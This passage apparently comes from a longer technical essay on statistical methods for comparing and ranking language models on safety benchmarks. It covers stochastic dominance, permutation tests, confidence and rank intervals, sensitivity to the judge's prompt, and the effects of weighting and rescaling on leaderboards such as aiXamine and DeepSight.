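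Describing differences in severity as meaningful therefore also affects the comparison. If the models being compared produced failures at every severity from 0 to 10, A and B would be equal under GSD when the analyst declared those differences meaningful, and incomparable when the analyst treated severity only as a ranking. Neither choice gives the second-order verdict that A is better, because that verdict depends on an assumption about the evaluators' attitude to risk, and GSD involves assumptions only about the measurements.

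### Three classifiers on four data sets

The small example that Jansen and colleagues use for the Pareto front also shows how GSD can shrink it.

| Data set | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, slow | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.80, medium | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.90, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.95, slow | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C1 loses to C2 on every data set, and C2 and C3 make up the Pareto front.

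GSD treats the four data sets as equally likely draws from a larger population and compares only the distributions of rows. The analyst can therefore pair C3's results on data sets 1, 2, 3 and 4 with C2's results on 4, 3, 2 and 1. C3 is more accurate in the first pair (0.99 against 0.96), where both are slow, and the other three pairs are exact ties. Any utility function that respects the order of the rows gives C3 the higher average, so C3 dominates C2 and is alone on the GSD-front. The argument doesn't depend on distances between values, so it would also work if accuracy were a ranking.

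Jansen and colleagues prove in general that the GSD-front lies inside the Pareto front. If one model beats another on every data set, every allowed utility function gives the better model a higher value on each data set and so a higher average, which rules the other model out of the GSD-front. The Pareto front in this theorem compares models data set by data set, which is a very cautious standard. On mean scores, C3 already beats C2, with an average accuracy of 0.875 against 0.8675 and the same mix of training times.

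With many data sets, the cautious standard excludes almost no models. Jansen and colleagues compared seven standard classifiers on 80 data sets, using accuracy, training time and prediction time, with both times converted to ranks. All seven were on the Pareto front, because a classifier would have dropped out only if it had lost on all 80 data sets. Only random forests, CART (a decision-tree method) and nearest neighbours were on the GSD-front. CART dominated the other four classifiers.

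### The logic of the permutation test

A front computed from 80 data sets describes only those data sets, so Jansen and colleagues test whether a given classifier belongs to the front for the whole population of similar data sets. Their null hypothesis is that the classifier is not on that front, meaning that some rival dominates it. To reject this hypothesis, they have to rule out dominance by each rival in turn.

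For a rival R and a candidate C, the test finds the utility function least favourable to R and records d, the average utility of R minus that of C under that function. If R dominates C in the sample, d is zero or more. A clearly negative d means that at least one permissible evaluator prefers C. Chance could also produce a negative d, so the test pools the rows of both classifiers, splits them at random into two groups of the original size, and recalculates d, repeating the random split many times. If the real d is lower than about 95% of the reshuffled values, the test rejects the hypothesis that R dominates C. C has a statistically supported place on the front once the test has rejected dominance by every rival.

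The procedure was designed to detect incomparability. Passing is evidence that no rival dominates the candidate, but failing doesn't show that one does. A recently proposed rule-based classifier failed against five established ones on 62 data sets, and Jansen and colleagues concluded only that they could not rule out that it was dominated.

They also calculate how many data sets could have come from some arbitrary other source before a result loses significance. Support vector machines, another of the seven classifiers, passed against four of the other six, not including CART. That result would remain significant even if seven of the 80 data sets had come from another source.

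### An application to generated text

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*. They used 50 opening passages from Wikipedia and Wikinews, each with one continuation written by a person and five generated by the model Qwen 2.5 7B. Each of the five used a different decoding strategy, which is a rule for choosing the next word from the model's probabilities. The analysis treated the size of differences in Q\*Text, an automatic quality score, as meaningful. Two of the researchers also rated every text from 1 to 5 without knowing its origin, and the analysis used only the order of their ratings.

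Human writing passed all five pairwise tests at the 5% level, which supports placing it on the GSD-front. The result is fragile, because all five tests stay significant only if at most one of the 50 prompts came from an unrepresentative source.

The finding is also modest, because human text had the highest average on all three scores and so could not easily be dominated. It averaged 47.95 on Q\*Text, against 38.66 for the best decoding strategy. It averaged 3.08 and 3.44 with the two raters, whose highest averages for any strategy were 2.70 and 2.68. The test was not meant to show that human text dominates any strategy. Garces Arias and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid arbitrary weights, but Q\*Text is itself a weighted combination of coherence, diversity and a measure of predictability. GSD compares the three scores without weighting them against each other, but it does not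 remove the weights used to calculate a score.

### Violation ratios and the return of a full ranking

GSD may leave models unranked. Nitsure and colleagues, who first released their method in 2023, measure how close each pair comes to dominance and build a complete ranking from the results. In terms of severity, their first-order violation ratio for A over B is

ε(A, B) = ∫ (Q_A − Q_B)₊² dp ÷ ∫ (Q_A − Q_B)² dp,

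where the subscript + keeps positive gaps and replaces negative ones with zero. The top line covers only the positions where A is worse, and the bottom line covers them all. The ratio is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A.

In the worked case, A is worse than B by 1 at 81 positions and better by 9 at nine positions. The squared differences add up to 81 where A is worse and 729 where it is better. The ratio for A over B is therefore 81/810, or 0.1, and the ratio for B over A is 0.9. The second-order version uses running totals instead of single positions. It gives 0 for A over B and 1 for B over A, because A dominates B at that order.

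Each model's one-versus-all score is the average of its ratios against the other models, and the lowest score ranks first. In practice, Nitsure and colleagues test the differences between scores for significance and merge the pairwise results with a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank.

If A dominates B, A cannot finish below B, because A's ratio against any third model is no higher than B's. When neither model dominates the other, their order depends on assumptions that don't come from the data. One is squaring the gaps, which makes A nearly dominant at first order, even though an operator who pays for each failure would pay a tenth as much with B. Another is the division, which removes the size of the difference. A model that dominates another by one point on one prompt gets the same perfect 0 as a model that dominates by a wide margin.

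The averaging step also makes the order of two models depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose ten near-copies of B join the comparison, each with ten failures of severity 10 where B has nine. B dominates all of them, so its first-order score falls from 0.9 to 0.082. A has a ratio of about 0.09 against each copy, so its score falls only from 0.1 to 0.091. B is now ahead of A, although neither model has given any new responses. The second-order score avoids this reversal because A dominates B at second order, but the order of pairs that are incomparable at second order can still reverse in this way.

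To combine several measures, Nitsure and colleagues replace a response's score on each measure with its percentile among the pooled responses of all models, then take a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles, which they call a portfolio. This reintroduces weights, and the percentiles can also shrink the differences between the worst outcomes, which the method is supposed to preserve. Pooling the 2,000 responses of A and B gives harmless responses a value of 1, failures of severity 1 a value of 0.0495, and failures of severity 10 a value of 0.0045. The step from harmless to severity 1 is now 21 times as large as the step from severity 1 to severity 10. B's average becomes 0.991 and A's 0.914, and the second-order ratio favours B almost completely. Nitsure and colleagues designed the conversion for continuous scores, so a case with 1,901 tied responses is extreme, but percentiles always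 compress the distances between rare outcomes.

Their experiments still show why it is useful to look beyond counts of wins. They scored 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of how well each model followed the instruction. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, which is the average share of the other models that a model beats. It came near the bottom under all the other methods because its worst outputs were so poor.

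They also ranked five older models for toxicity, using about 200,000 completions from each and six toxicity measures. First-order and second-order scores gave the same ranking on the combined prompts, with MosaicML's MPT 30B first and Llama 2 70B last. Ranking the models separately on each measure and then merging the rankings also gave that order. Including the prompt in the text scored for toxicity mattered more, moving Falcon 40B from fourth to second.

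### Which prompt the failure came from

A distribution of outcomes records how often each outcome occurs, but not which prompt produced it. The definition of first-order dominance used in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit. One model dominates another if there is a way to pair their outcomes so that the first model's outcome is at least as good in every pair. The two outcomes in a pair can come from different prompts.

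A model can therefore dominate another model that beats it on most prompts. Suppose one model scores 5, 1, 2 and 3 on four prompts and another scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, where higher is better. The first model loses on three of the four prompts, but it dominates because its sorted scores are 1, 2, 3 and 5, while the second model's are 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the classifier example, C3 dominates C2 but has an accuracy of only 0.75 on data set 4, where C2 reaches 0.96, so C2 is the better choice for someone whose data resemble data set 4.

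Ignoring the link makes sense if the prompts are interchangeable samples of a developer's intended use. It makes less sense if the prompts cover self-harm, fraud and weapons and the developer runs a counselling service, because responses with the same severity label in different categories may not be equally serious for that developer.

Rioux and colleagues object that collapsing several measures into one portfolio ignores the dependence between them. Their method compares models using each response's full set of scores, so it can account for whether a model's privacy failures and toxic outputs tend to occur in the same responses. It still does not use the fact that two models answered the same prompt. *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications* addresses that kind of dependence between the two quantities being compared, and applies its criterion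 to investment portfolios.

A distribution of response severities leaves out how severe each prompt was. A response labelled Medium counts the same whether its prompt was High or Safe, although the model has introduced harm that nobody requested only if the prompt was Safe. Hu and colleagues compared the severity of each response with that of its prompt and found that 61% of responses were less severe, 36% were equally severe and 3% were more severe.

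The simplest fix is to compare distributions separately within each category of prompt, which is close to Jansen and colleagues' proposal to group data sets by their characteristics. An operator would then rank one model above another only if it dominated in every category. Better results on self-harm prompts could no longer offset worse results on fraud prompts, but each comparison would use fewer prompts and more pairs of models would go unranked.

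## Sampling error, judges and ambiguous labels

Some pairs of models can't be ranked even on one measure. GPT-4o and Mistral-Small are probably such a pair on Sandbagging, where a 0.09-point gap stopped GPT-4o from dominating Mistral-Small. Even with 1,200 questions, switching to a new set would typically change a score near 80% by more than a point.

### Overlapping intervals

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. For a pass-or-fail test with n questions and a score of p, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

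√(p(1 − p)/n).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true value.

Suppose three more invented models face the same 500 misuse attempts.

| Model | Attempts resisted | Score (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 90.0 | 87.4 to 92.6 |
| B | 438 | 87.6 | 84.7 to 90.5 |
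| C | 420 | 84.0 | 80.8 to 87.2 |

Under a cautious rule, one model ranks above another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. If A's interval lies entirely above C's but B's overlaps both, the rule ranks A above C and leaves B unranked against either. The result is a partial order on a single measure. The two unranked pairs can't both be ties, because A would then tie with C.

The psychologist Duncan Luce described this pattern in 1956 as a model of human preference. Someone who wants more of a substance may notice a difference of two grams but not of one. They then prefer 12 grams to 10, but have no preference between 10 and 11 or between 11 and 12. Luce called an order with a fixed threshold like this a semiorder. Peter Fishburn later studied interval orders, in which the intervals can have different lengths. Test results require this more general version, because a model tested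 on only 50 prompts might have an interval 20 points wide. That interval could overlap the intervals of three other models that don't overlap one another, which is impossible with a fixed threshold.

### Testing the difference directly

Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ. If two independent scores each have a standard error of s, their difference has a standard error of 1.41s, so a gap of 2.77s is significant at the 5% level, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92s. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, overlap between 84% intervals came closest to matching a 5% test. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the belief that overlap means "no significant difference" as a common error.

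The overlap rule also doesn't account for the models being tested on the same prompts. A paired test subtracts one model's result from the other's on each prompt and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. Suppose A and B both failed on 42 prompts, A alone failed on 8 and B alone failed on 20. A's lead of 2.4 points then has a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.5, so A is ahead. If instead both failed on only 7 prompts, A alone failed on 43 and B alone failed on 55, the lead is still 2.4 points, but the interval is −1.5 to 6.3. The table above would be identical in both cases, so readers need the results for each prompt, or at least the correlation between the models' results, to know whether A beats B.

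For the same reason, Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that one error bar per model can't serve every comparison on a leaderboard. Wang distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise from a model answering the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest gap that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect is about 11 points. Pairing the models' results by question reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

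Other errors make confidence intervals too narrow. Questions about the same passage of text are not independent, and when Miller allowed for this on one reading test, the standard error tripled. A safety test that wraps the same harmful request in ten different jailbreaks probably has the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap.

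### Confidence intervals for ranks

Pairwise tests can show which ranks a model might really hold. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculate a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst as the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. With the overlap verdicts above, A's interval is 1 to 2, B's is 1 to 3 and C's is 2 to 3. If a paired test also puts A above B, A is first, and B and C share the interval 2 to 3. Each test must be stricter when there are many models, because about nine or ten of the 190 pairs among 20 equal models would differ "significantly" at the 5% level by chance.

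The intervals also depend on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 results per model as separate observations, the intervals were narrow enough to give every model its own rank. When they treated each subject as one observation, the intervals overlapped and three models could have been fourth. The narrow intervals apply only to those questions and prompts, so the wider ones are needed to show how the models might rank on new subjects.

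With 95% probability, a rank interval can cover one model's true rank, or a set of wider intervals can cover every model's true rank at once. *csranks* (2024), a paper on a statistical software package, illustrates both with countries' mathematics scores in the PISA school tests. The interval for the United Kingdom alone runs from rank 7 to 23. In the set that covers all countries at once, Germany's interval runs from 7 to 24, but Colombia's contains only rank 37. Ranks are often most uncertain in the middle of a ranking, where many scores lie close together.

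The bootstrap, another way to build rank intervals, redraws the test questions at random many times and ranks the models again each time. It can fail when models are truly tied. In simulations with ties, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests.

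Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, address this problem by repeatedly sampling fewer questions than the test contains. They applied the method to 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Two models tied for first at 79.2%, but each had an 80% rank interval of 1 to 6. A model that comes first has usually had some luck, and Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' score. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

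Xu and colleagues also group models into tiers, adding models from the top down as long as all the rank intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 models. In the three-model case, the intervals 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3 all contain rank 2, so this rule would put A and C in the same tier even though A is clearly better. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, instead defines its top tier by the lower end of the leading model's confidence interval. That would put A and B in the top tier and leave C out, although B and C can't be told apart. Any division of these three models into tiers must either put A and C together or separate two models that can't be told apart.

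### Ignoring small gaps on several measures

A statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an indifference margin, such as two percentage points, and testing whether the gap exceeds it. This works for one measure, but a margin can cause problems when a leaderboard applies dominance to several measures.

Suppose one model beats another if it is more than three points ahead on at least one measure and no more than three points behind on any. Model A can then beat model B, B can beat model C, and C can beat A.

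| Model | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 84 | 82 | 80 |
| Y | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| Z | 82 | 80 | 84 |

X is four points ahead of Y on measure 1 and two points behind on the others, so X beats Y. In the same way, Y beats Z and Z beats X. This happens, as in Hedden's example with the grades "high", "low" and "other", because one model can be "not worse" than a second on a measure, and the second "not worse" than a third, even though the first is worse than the third.

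Operators can avoid cycles by requiring a clear lead on every measure, but that rule ranks very few pairs. It might rank none in the DeepSight table, where both dominance relations depend on a tie or a tiny lead.

### A test that could not separate 20 models

For *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) wrote ten safety policies on subjects such as self-harm, privacy and misinformation and generated, for each policy, 25 prompts designed to make a model break it. Removing 24 prompts with inconsistent scoring left 226 prompts and 4,520 responses, which an AI rater marked safe or unsafe. The rater agreed with a human on 93% of a sample.

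Average safety scores ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Command R. An analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages differ more than chance would explain, was significant (p = 0.04). Contreras then compared every pair of models using Tukey's test, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%, and found no significant differences. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) shows how to turn Tukey's test into rank intervals. Here, every model's interval would run from 1 to 20.

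But the test had almost no chance of finding a difference. It used ten observations per model, one for each policy, and the average variance of a model's ten scores was about 635. With 20 models, two averages had to differ by about

5.1 × √(635/10) ≈ 41 points,

where 5.1 is the critical value for Tukey's test. The largest gap was 34 points.

Contreras blames the small number of evaluations per model, but the choice of an unpaired test also contributed. Most of the variance arose because some policies were much harder than others for every model. The average score was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Comparing models within each policy removes those shared differences. The published averages and standard deviations imply a remaining variance of about 166, which lowers the required gap to about 21 points. About 30 of the 190 pairs of models differ by more than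 that, and every one of those pairs includes one model from the top half of the ranking and one from the bottom half.

Even that calculation treats the ten policies as a sample from many possible ones. A developer who cared only about these ten could treat the prompts as the sample, and the gap between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Command R would then be about eight standard errors. The finding of "no significant pair" therefore came from the choice of analysis and isn't evidence that the models were equally safe. The top five models, however, lie within one point of each other, and no reasonable analysis of 226 prompts is likely to establish their order.

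### Twelve wordings of the judge's instructions

Many safety tests use a language model as a judge, with a prompt that tells it how to label each response. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much that prompt matters. Six models each responded once to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, itself one of the six, judged the responses under 12 different prompts. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim analysis or a single overall verdict, with or without an expert persona for the judge. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

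The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Rewording the prompt while keeping the same kind of analysis and persona setting moved the share by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. Copyright requests, a quarter of the set, were by far the most sensitive category, with a swing of 39.6 points.

The rankings changed much less than the rates, because a stricter prompt tended to raise most models' rates together. Zhang measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged 0.89 across all pairs of prompts. Six models form 15 pairs, so switching prompts typically reversed the order of roughly one pair.

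Most of the disagreements were in the middle of the ranking. Zhang redrew the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two prompts ranked a pair of models differently. For GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened in 83.6% of the redraws. That figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because one prompt out of 12 that differs from the rest is enough to count. On the original requests, Sonnet had the lower harmful rate under nine prompts and GLM-5 under two, and they tied under the remaining one.

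DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt. The safest end of the ranking was less stable, though Zhang describes both ends as stable. MiniMax M2 was the safest model under most prompts but tied with GPT-4.1 under one, and the order of those two models depended on the prompt in 51.5% of the redraws.

In a second experiment with three judge models, average tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs out of 15. Each judge used only some of the prompts, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording.

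Adding more harmful requests to the test would not remove the differences between these prompts' results, because each prompt would still have its own standard. Human labels could show which prompt best follows a stated definition of harm, but Zhang had no such labels. Before anyone can label a response that paraphrases a copyrighted text, someone must decide whether paraphrase counts as harm.

### When the judge can't say

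Some judges can also label a response "ambiguous". *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small language models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. On most of the safety tests, a harmful response scored 0, a safe one 1 and an ambiguous one 0.5. Small models often produce irrelevant or meaningless text, which is neither harmful nor a refusal. When GPT-4o judged 16 of the models on HarmBench, it labelled 55% of responses ambiguous.

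Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings after scoring ambiguous responses as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, or leaving them out. On HarmBench, the average gap between a model's best and worst rank was 7.4 places out of 16. On Simple Safety Tests, which has short and plainly unsafe prompts, only 6% of responses were ambiguous and the average gap was less than one place. Three of the models' results on AirBench, a test based on regulations and company policies, show how these scoring choices change the rankings.

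| Model | Harmful (%) | Ambiguous (%) | Safe (%) | Score if ambiguous = 0 | = 0.5 | = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 24 | 17 | 59 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 42 | 8 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| OPT-125M | 11 | 81 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

OPT-125M moves from last to first even though its responses stay the same. It overtakes Llama once an ambiguous response is worth more than about 0.58. Gemma stays above Llama at every value because it has fewer harmful responses and more safe ones. The value of an ambiguous response in effect sets how much avoiding harmful answers counts relative to giving clearly safe ones. The order of two models depends on how ambiguous responses are treated when each model is better on one of these measures, but no treatment can reverse the order if one model is at least as good on both.

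Shaik and colleagues propose a diagnostic score that multiplies the usual average by the share of responses that are not ambiguous. This penalises models with many ambiguous responses, like OPT-125M, but it can also rank a model below one that gives more harmful responses and fewer safe ones. On AirBench, StableLM 2 gave harmful responses 12% of the time and safe ones 51%, compared with 42% and 50% for Llama 3.2-1B. StableLM's adjusted score is still lower, at 0.44 to Llama's 0.49, because more of its responses were ambiguous. Reporting the harmful, safe and ambiguous shares separately avoids this problem.

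The difficulty is greatest for weak models. Shaik and colleagues found far fewer ambiguous labels in published AirBench results for models with at least 7 billion parameters, so the size of these reversals provides little evidence about rankings of leading models.

### What more data can settle

Sampling error shrinks as a test grows. If A, B and C in the first example kept the same scores on 5,000 prompts, their intervals would be 89.2 to 90.8, 86.7 to 88.5 and 83.0 to 85.0, and the overlap rule would rank all three. More prompts don't resolve a conflict between measures, and they can reveal new ones. For example, when two models seem level on over-refusal, a larger test can show that the one with the better misuse score does worse on over-refusal.

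The two kinds of incomparability can also form different patterns. In the DeepSight table, GPT-4o dominates Gemma, and Llama dominates InternLM, but GPT-4o does not dominate InternLM, and Llama does not dominate Gemma. Intervals on a single scale can't produce this pattern. If GPT-4o's interval lies above Gemma's, and Llama's lies above InternLM's, then the stronger model whose interval has the higher lower end must lie above both Gemma and InternLM. A single column of scores can't represent DeepSight's dominance relations, however wide the error bars.

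## Weighted averages

The simplest way to turn many measures into a single column is to average them, as the DeepSight leaderboard does with its nine. An average is a special case of the weighted sum

S(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where a₁ to aₙ are model A's scores on n measures. The weights w₁ to wₙ are zero or more and add up to 1. In an ordinary average, every weight is 1/n. The formula comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that develops methods for choosing between options with conflicting advantages. The US Army used it to score about 100 installations before a round of base closures in 2005, according to Parnell and Trainor (2009) in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*.

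Model A ranks above model B when

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ) > 0,

so only the differences between the two models matter. In the first example with two measures, A's 10-point lead on misuse outweighs B's 15-point lead on harmless requests only if misuse has more than one and a half times the weight. The weights set a rate of exchange between the measures. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off in the same way, as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another.

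### Weights depend on scales

An operator who calls privacy "twice as important" as code security has not said how many points of one are worth a point of the other, which a weighted average requires. Parnell and Trainor say that such importance weights have no mathematical definition, and they recommend swing weights instead. These are based on a question that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa asked in 1976. The decision-maker imagines an option with the worst score on every measure, chooses which one measure to raise from its worst level to its best, and judges how much more that improvement is worth than raising any other measure from worst to best.

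The aiXamine leaderboard shows how much the ranking depends on the range of scores. Deniz and colleagues ran 46 tests on 121 models, grouped the tests into nine measures scored from 0 to 100, and ranked the models by their unweighted mean score across the nine. Some model labels are shortened: "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Claude-4.5 | Gemma4-26B | GPT-4o | Range in top 20 |
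|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misleading wording | 71.6 | 77.2 | 61.6 | 70.1 | 62.6 | 61.6 to 77.2 |
| Code security | 79.7 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 76.4 | 73.1 | 68.0 to 80.1 |
| Fairness and bias | 68.8 | 76.7 | 62.7 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 58.9 to 79.0 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 83.9 | 82.7 | 80.8 | 73.2 | 77.5 | 58.4 to 83.9 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 90.2 | 70.3 | 98.5 | 72.7 | 51.4 | 47.4 to 99.5 |
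| Privacy | 69.4 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 91.1 | 48.4 to 91.1 |
| Robustness to unusual styles | 89.5 | 91.6 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 82.4 to 91.6 |
| Avoiding over-refusal | 87.9 | 94.4 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 94.4 | 67.2 to 94.4 |
| Safety alignment | 95.6 | 93.2 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 85.2 to 99.3 |
| Mean | 81.8 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 73.4 to 81.8 |
| Rank by mean | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | |

Among the top 20 models, scores for jailbreak resistance span 52.1 points, and scores for robustness to unusual styles span only 9.2. Suppose an evaluator values going from the worst score to the best four times as much for jailbreaks as for unusual styles. Each jailbreak point is then worth 4/52.1, or 0.077, and each point for unusual styles is worth 1/9.2, or 0.109. This evaluator would probably say that jailbreaks matter more, but should give them less weight per point.

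People tend to ignore ranges when they state weights directly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which directly stated importance weights did not change with the range of outcomes, although in theory they should have. Parnell and Trainor found the same habit in their students, who said they understood swing weights and then went back to weighting by importance.

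The equal weights in aiXamine also involve some less visible choices about scale. Most tests report the share of acceptable responses, but one privacy test reports a correlation with human judgments. Deniz and colleagues rescale it from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], which halves every difference between models on that test. Each measure is an average of its own tests. Hallucination has seven tests and robustness to unusual styles has one, so the style test counts seven times as much in the overall score as any single hallucination test.

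### Weights and the Pareto front

If A dominates B, A scores at least as well on every measure, so no non-negative weights can put B ahead. But if B is better on even one measure, putting all the weight on that measure puts B ahead. A weighted average with positive weights therefore keeps every dominance relation and also orders the incomparable pairs.

A model on the Pareto front may not come first under any weights. Suppose three models score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two measures. None dominates another. If the measures have weights w and 1 − w, the models' weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two sums is always at least 5, so the third model never wins, although it is the only one without a zero. If it scored (6, 6), it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

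The same thing happens on aiXamine. Qwen3.5-35B is on the top-20 front only because it scores 0.1 points higher than the larger Qwen3.5-122B on safety alignment. But a mixture of 90% of Qwen3.5-122B's scores and 10% of Claude-4.5's is higher than Qwen3.5-35B's scores on all nine measures, so at least one of those two models has a higher weighted sum than Qwen3.5-35B, whatever the weights. A developer could get the mixture's scores, on average, by sending a random tenth of requests to Claude-4.5 and the rest to Qwen3.5-122B. If the developer can use only one model, though, it makes sense to choose a balanced model over either of two lopsided ones, and no weighted sum can express that preference in the (4, 4) example.

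### How rescaling lets other models decide

Operators whose measures come in different units, such as percentages and seconds, have to convert them to a common scale before averaging. A popular method is min–max rescaling, which replaces a score x with

(x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest),

so that the worst model listed gets 0 and the best gets 1. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) warns that a ranking can depend on the choice of scoring scales even when the weights stay constant. With min–max rescaling, the scale depends on which models are in the table.

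Deniz and colleagues do not rescale this way, but doing so would change their ranking. Rescaling each measure over the top 20 models, averaging the results and multiplying by 100 gives Gemini 3 a score of 75.1 and GPT-5 a score of 74.3, so GPT-5 loses first place. Adding R1-Llama3.1-8B, which has the lowest mean in the extended aiXamine table, raises GPT-5's score to 81.3 and Gemini 3's to 79.9. This puts GPT-5 first again, although the new model ranks last and the two leaders' results on the underlying tests have not changed.

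The order changes because R1-Llama3.1-8B scores only 2.6 on resistance to misleading wording and 10.0 on robustness to unusual styles. Gemini 3 leads GPT-5 on both. When scores on unusual styles ranged from 82.4 to 91.6, its 2.1-point lead there counted as much as 11.9 points of jailbreak resistance. R1-Llama3.1-8B extends that range down to 10.0, so the same lead now counts only as much as 1.4 points of jailbreak resistance.

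This breaks a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the order of two models not depend on any third model's scores. The problem comes from keeping the weights fixed while the ranges change. An evaluator could restore the original order by answering the swing question again for the new ranges, because larger ranges would get larger weights. A scale with fixed ends, such as 0% and 100% of prompts, avoids the problem.

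### Geometric means and worst scores

A weighted sum lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. On aiXamine, GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy. In Contreras's policy tests, all six models with averages above 83% failed to give safe responses to most of the privacy and impersonation prompts.

Two other rules limit how much a high score can make up for a low one. The geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. A fall from 50 to 45 therefore lowers the result as much as a fall from 90 to 81, since both are 10% losses, and a single zero makes the result zero. The worst-score rule ranks each model only by its lowest score. Both rules put the (4, 4) model first. The results for the top 20 models on aiXamine follow.

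| Rule | First | Second | Third | Rank of Claude-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | GPT-5 (81.8) | Gemini 3 (80.6) | Gemma4-31B (80.0) | 4 |
| Jailbreak resistance and privacy counted double | Claude-4.5 (81.56) | GPT-5 (81.47) | GPT-120B (79.7) | 1 |
| Min–max rescaling, equal weights | Gemini 3 (75.1) | GPT-5 (74.3) | Gemma4-31B (71.2) | 8 |
| Geometric mean | GPT-5 (81.3) | Gemini 3 (80.0) | Gemma4-31B (79.6) | 4 |
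| Worst score | Gemma4-26B (70.1) | Gemma4-31B (69.6) | GPT-5 (68.8) | 6 |

The geometric mean changes the ranking little here. The top eight models keep their order because few of their scores are low enough to pull their averages down much. Qwen3.5-27B, which has a privacy score of 48.4, falls below GPT-20B and Grok 4.

A less obvious weakness of the geometric mean is that it can rank models differently depending on whether it uses scores or failure rates. Subtracting each score from 100 gives a kind of failure rate, where lower is better. An ordinary average gives the same ranking with either measure. But the geometric mean of the failure rates is 13.7 for Claude-4.5 and 15.4 for GPT-5, which puts Claude-4.5 first. On jailbreaks, Claude-4.5's score is only 9% higher than GPT-5's (98.5 against 90.2), but its failure rate is 85% lower (1.5 against 9.8). Someone who cares about the number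 of successful attacks may well find it more natural to compare failure rates.

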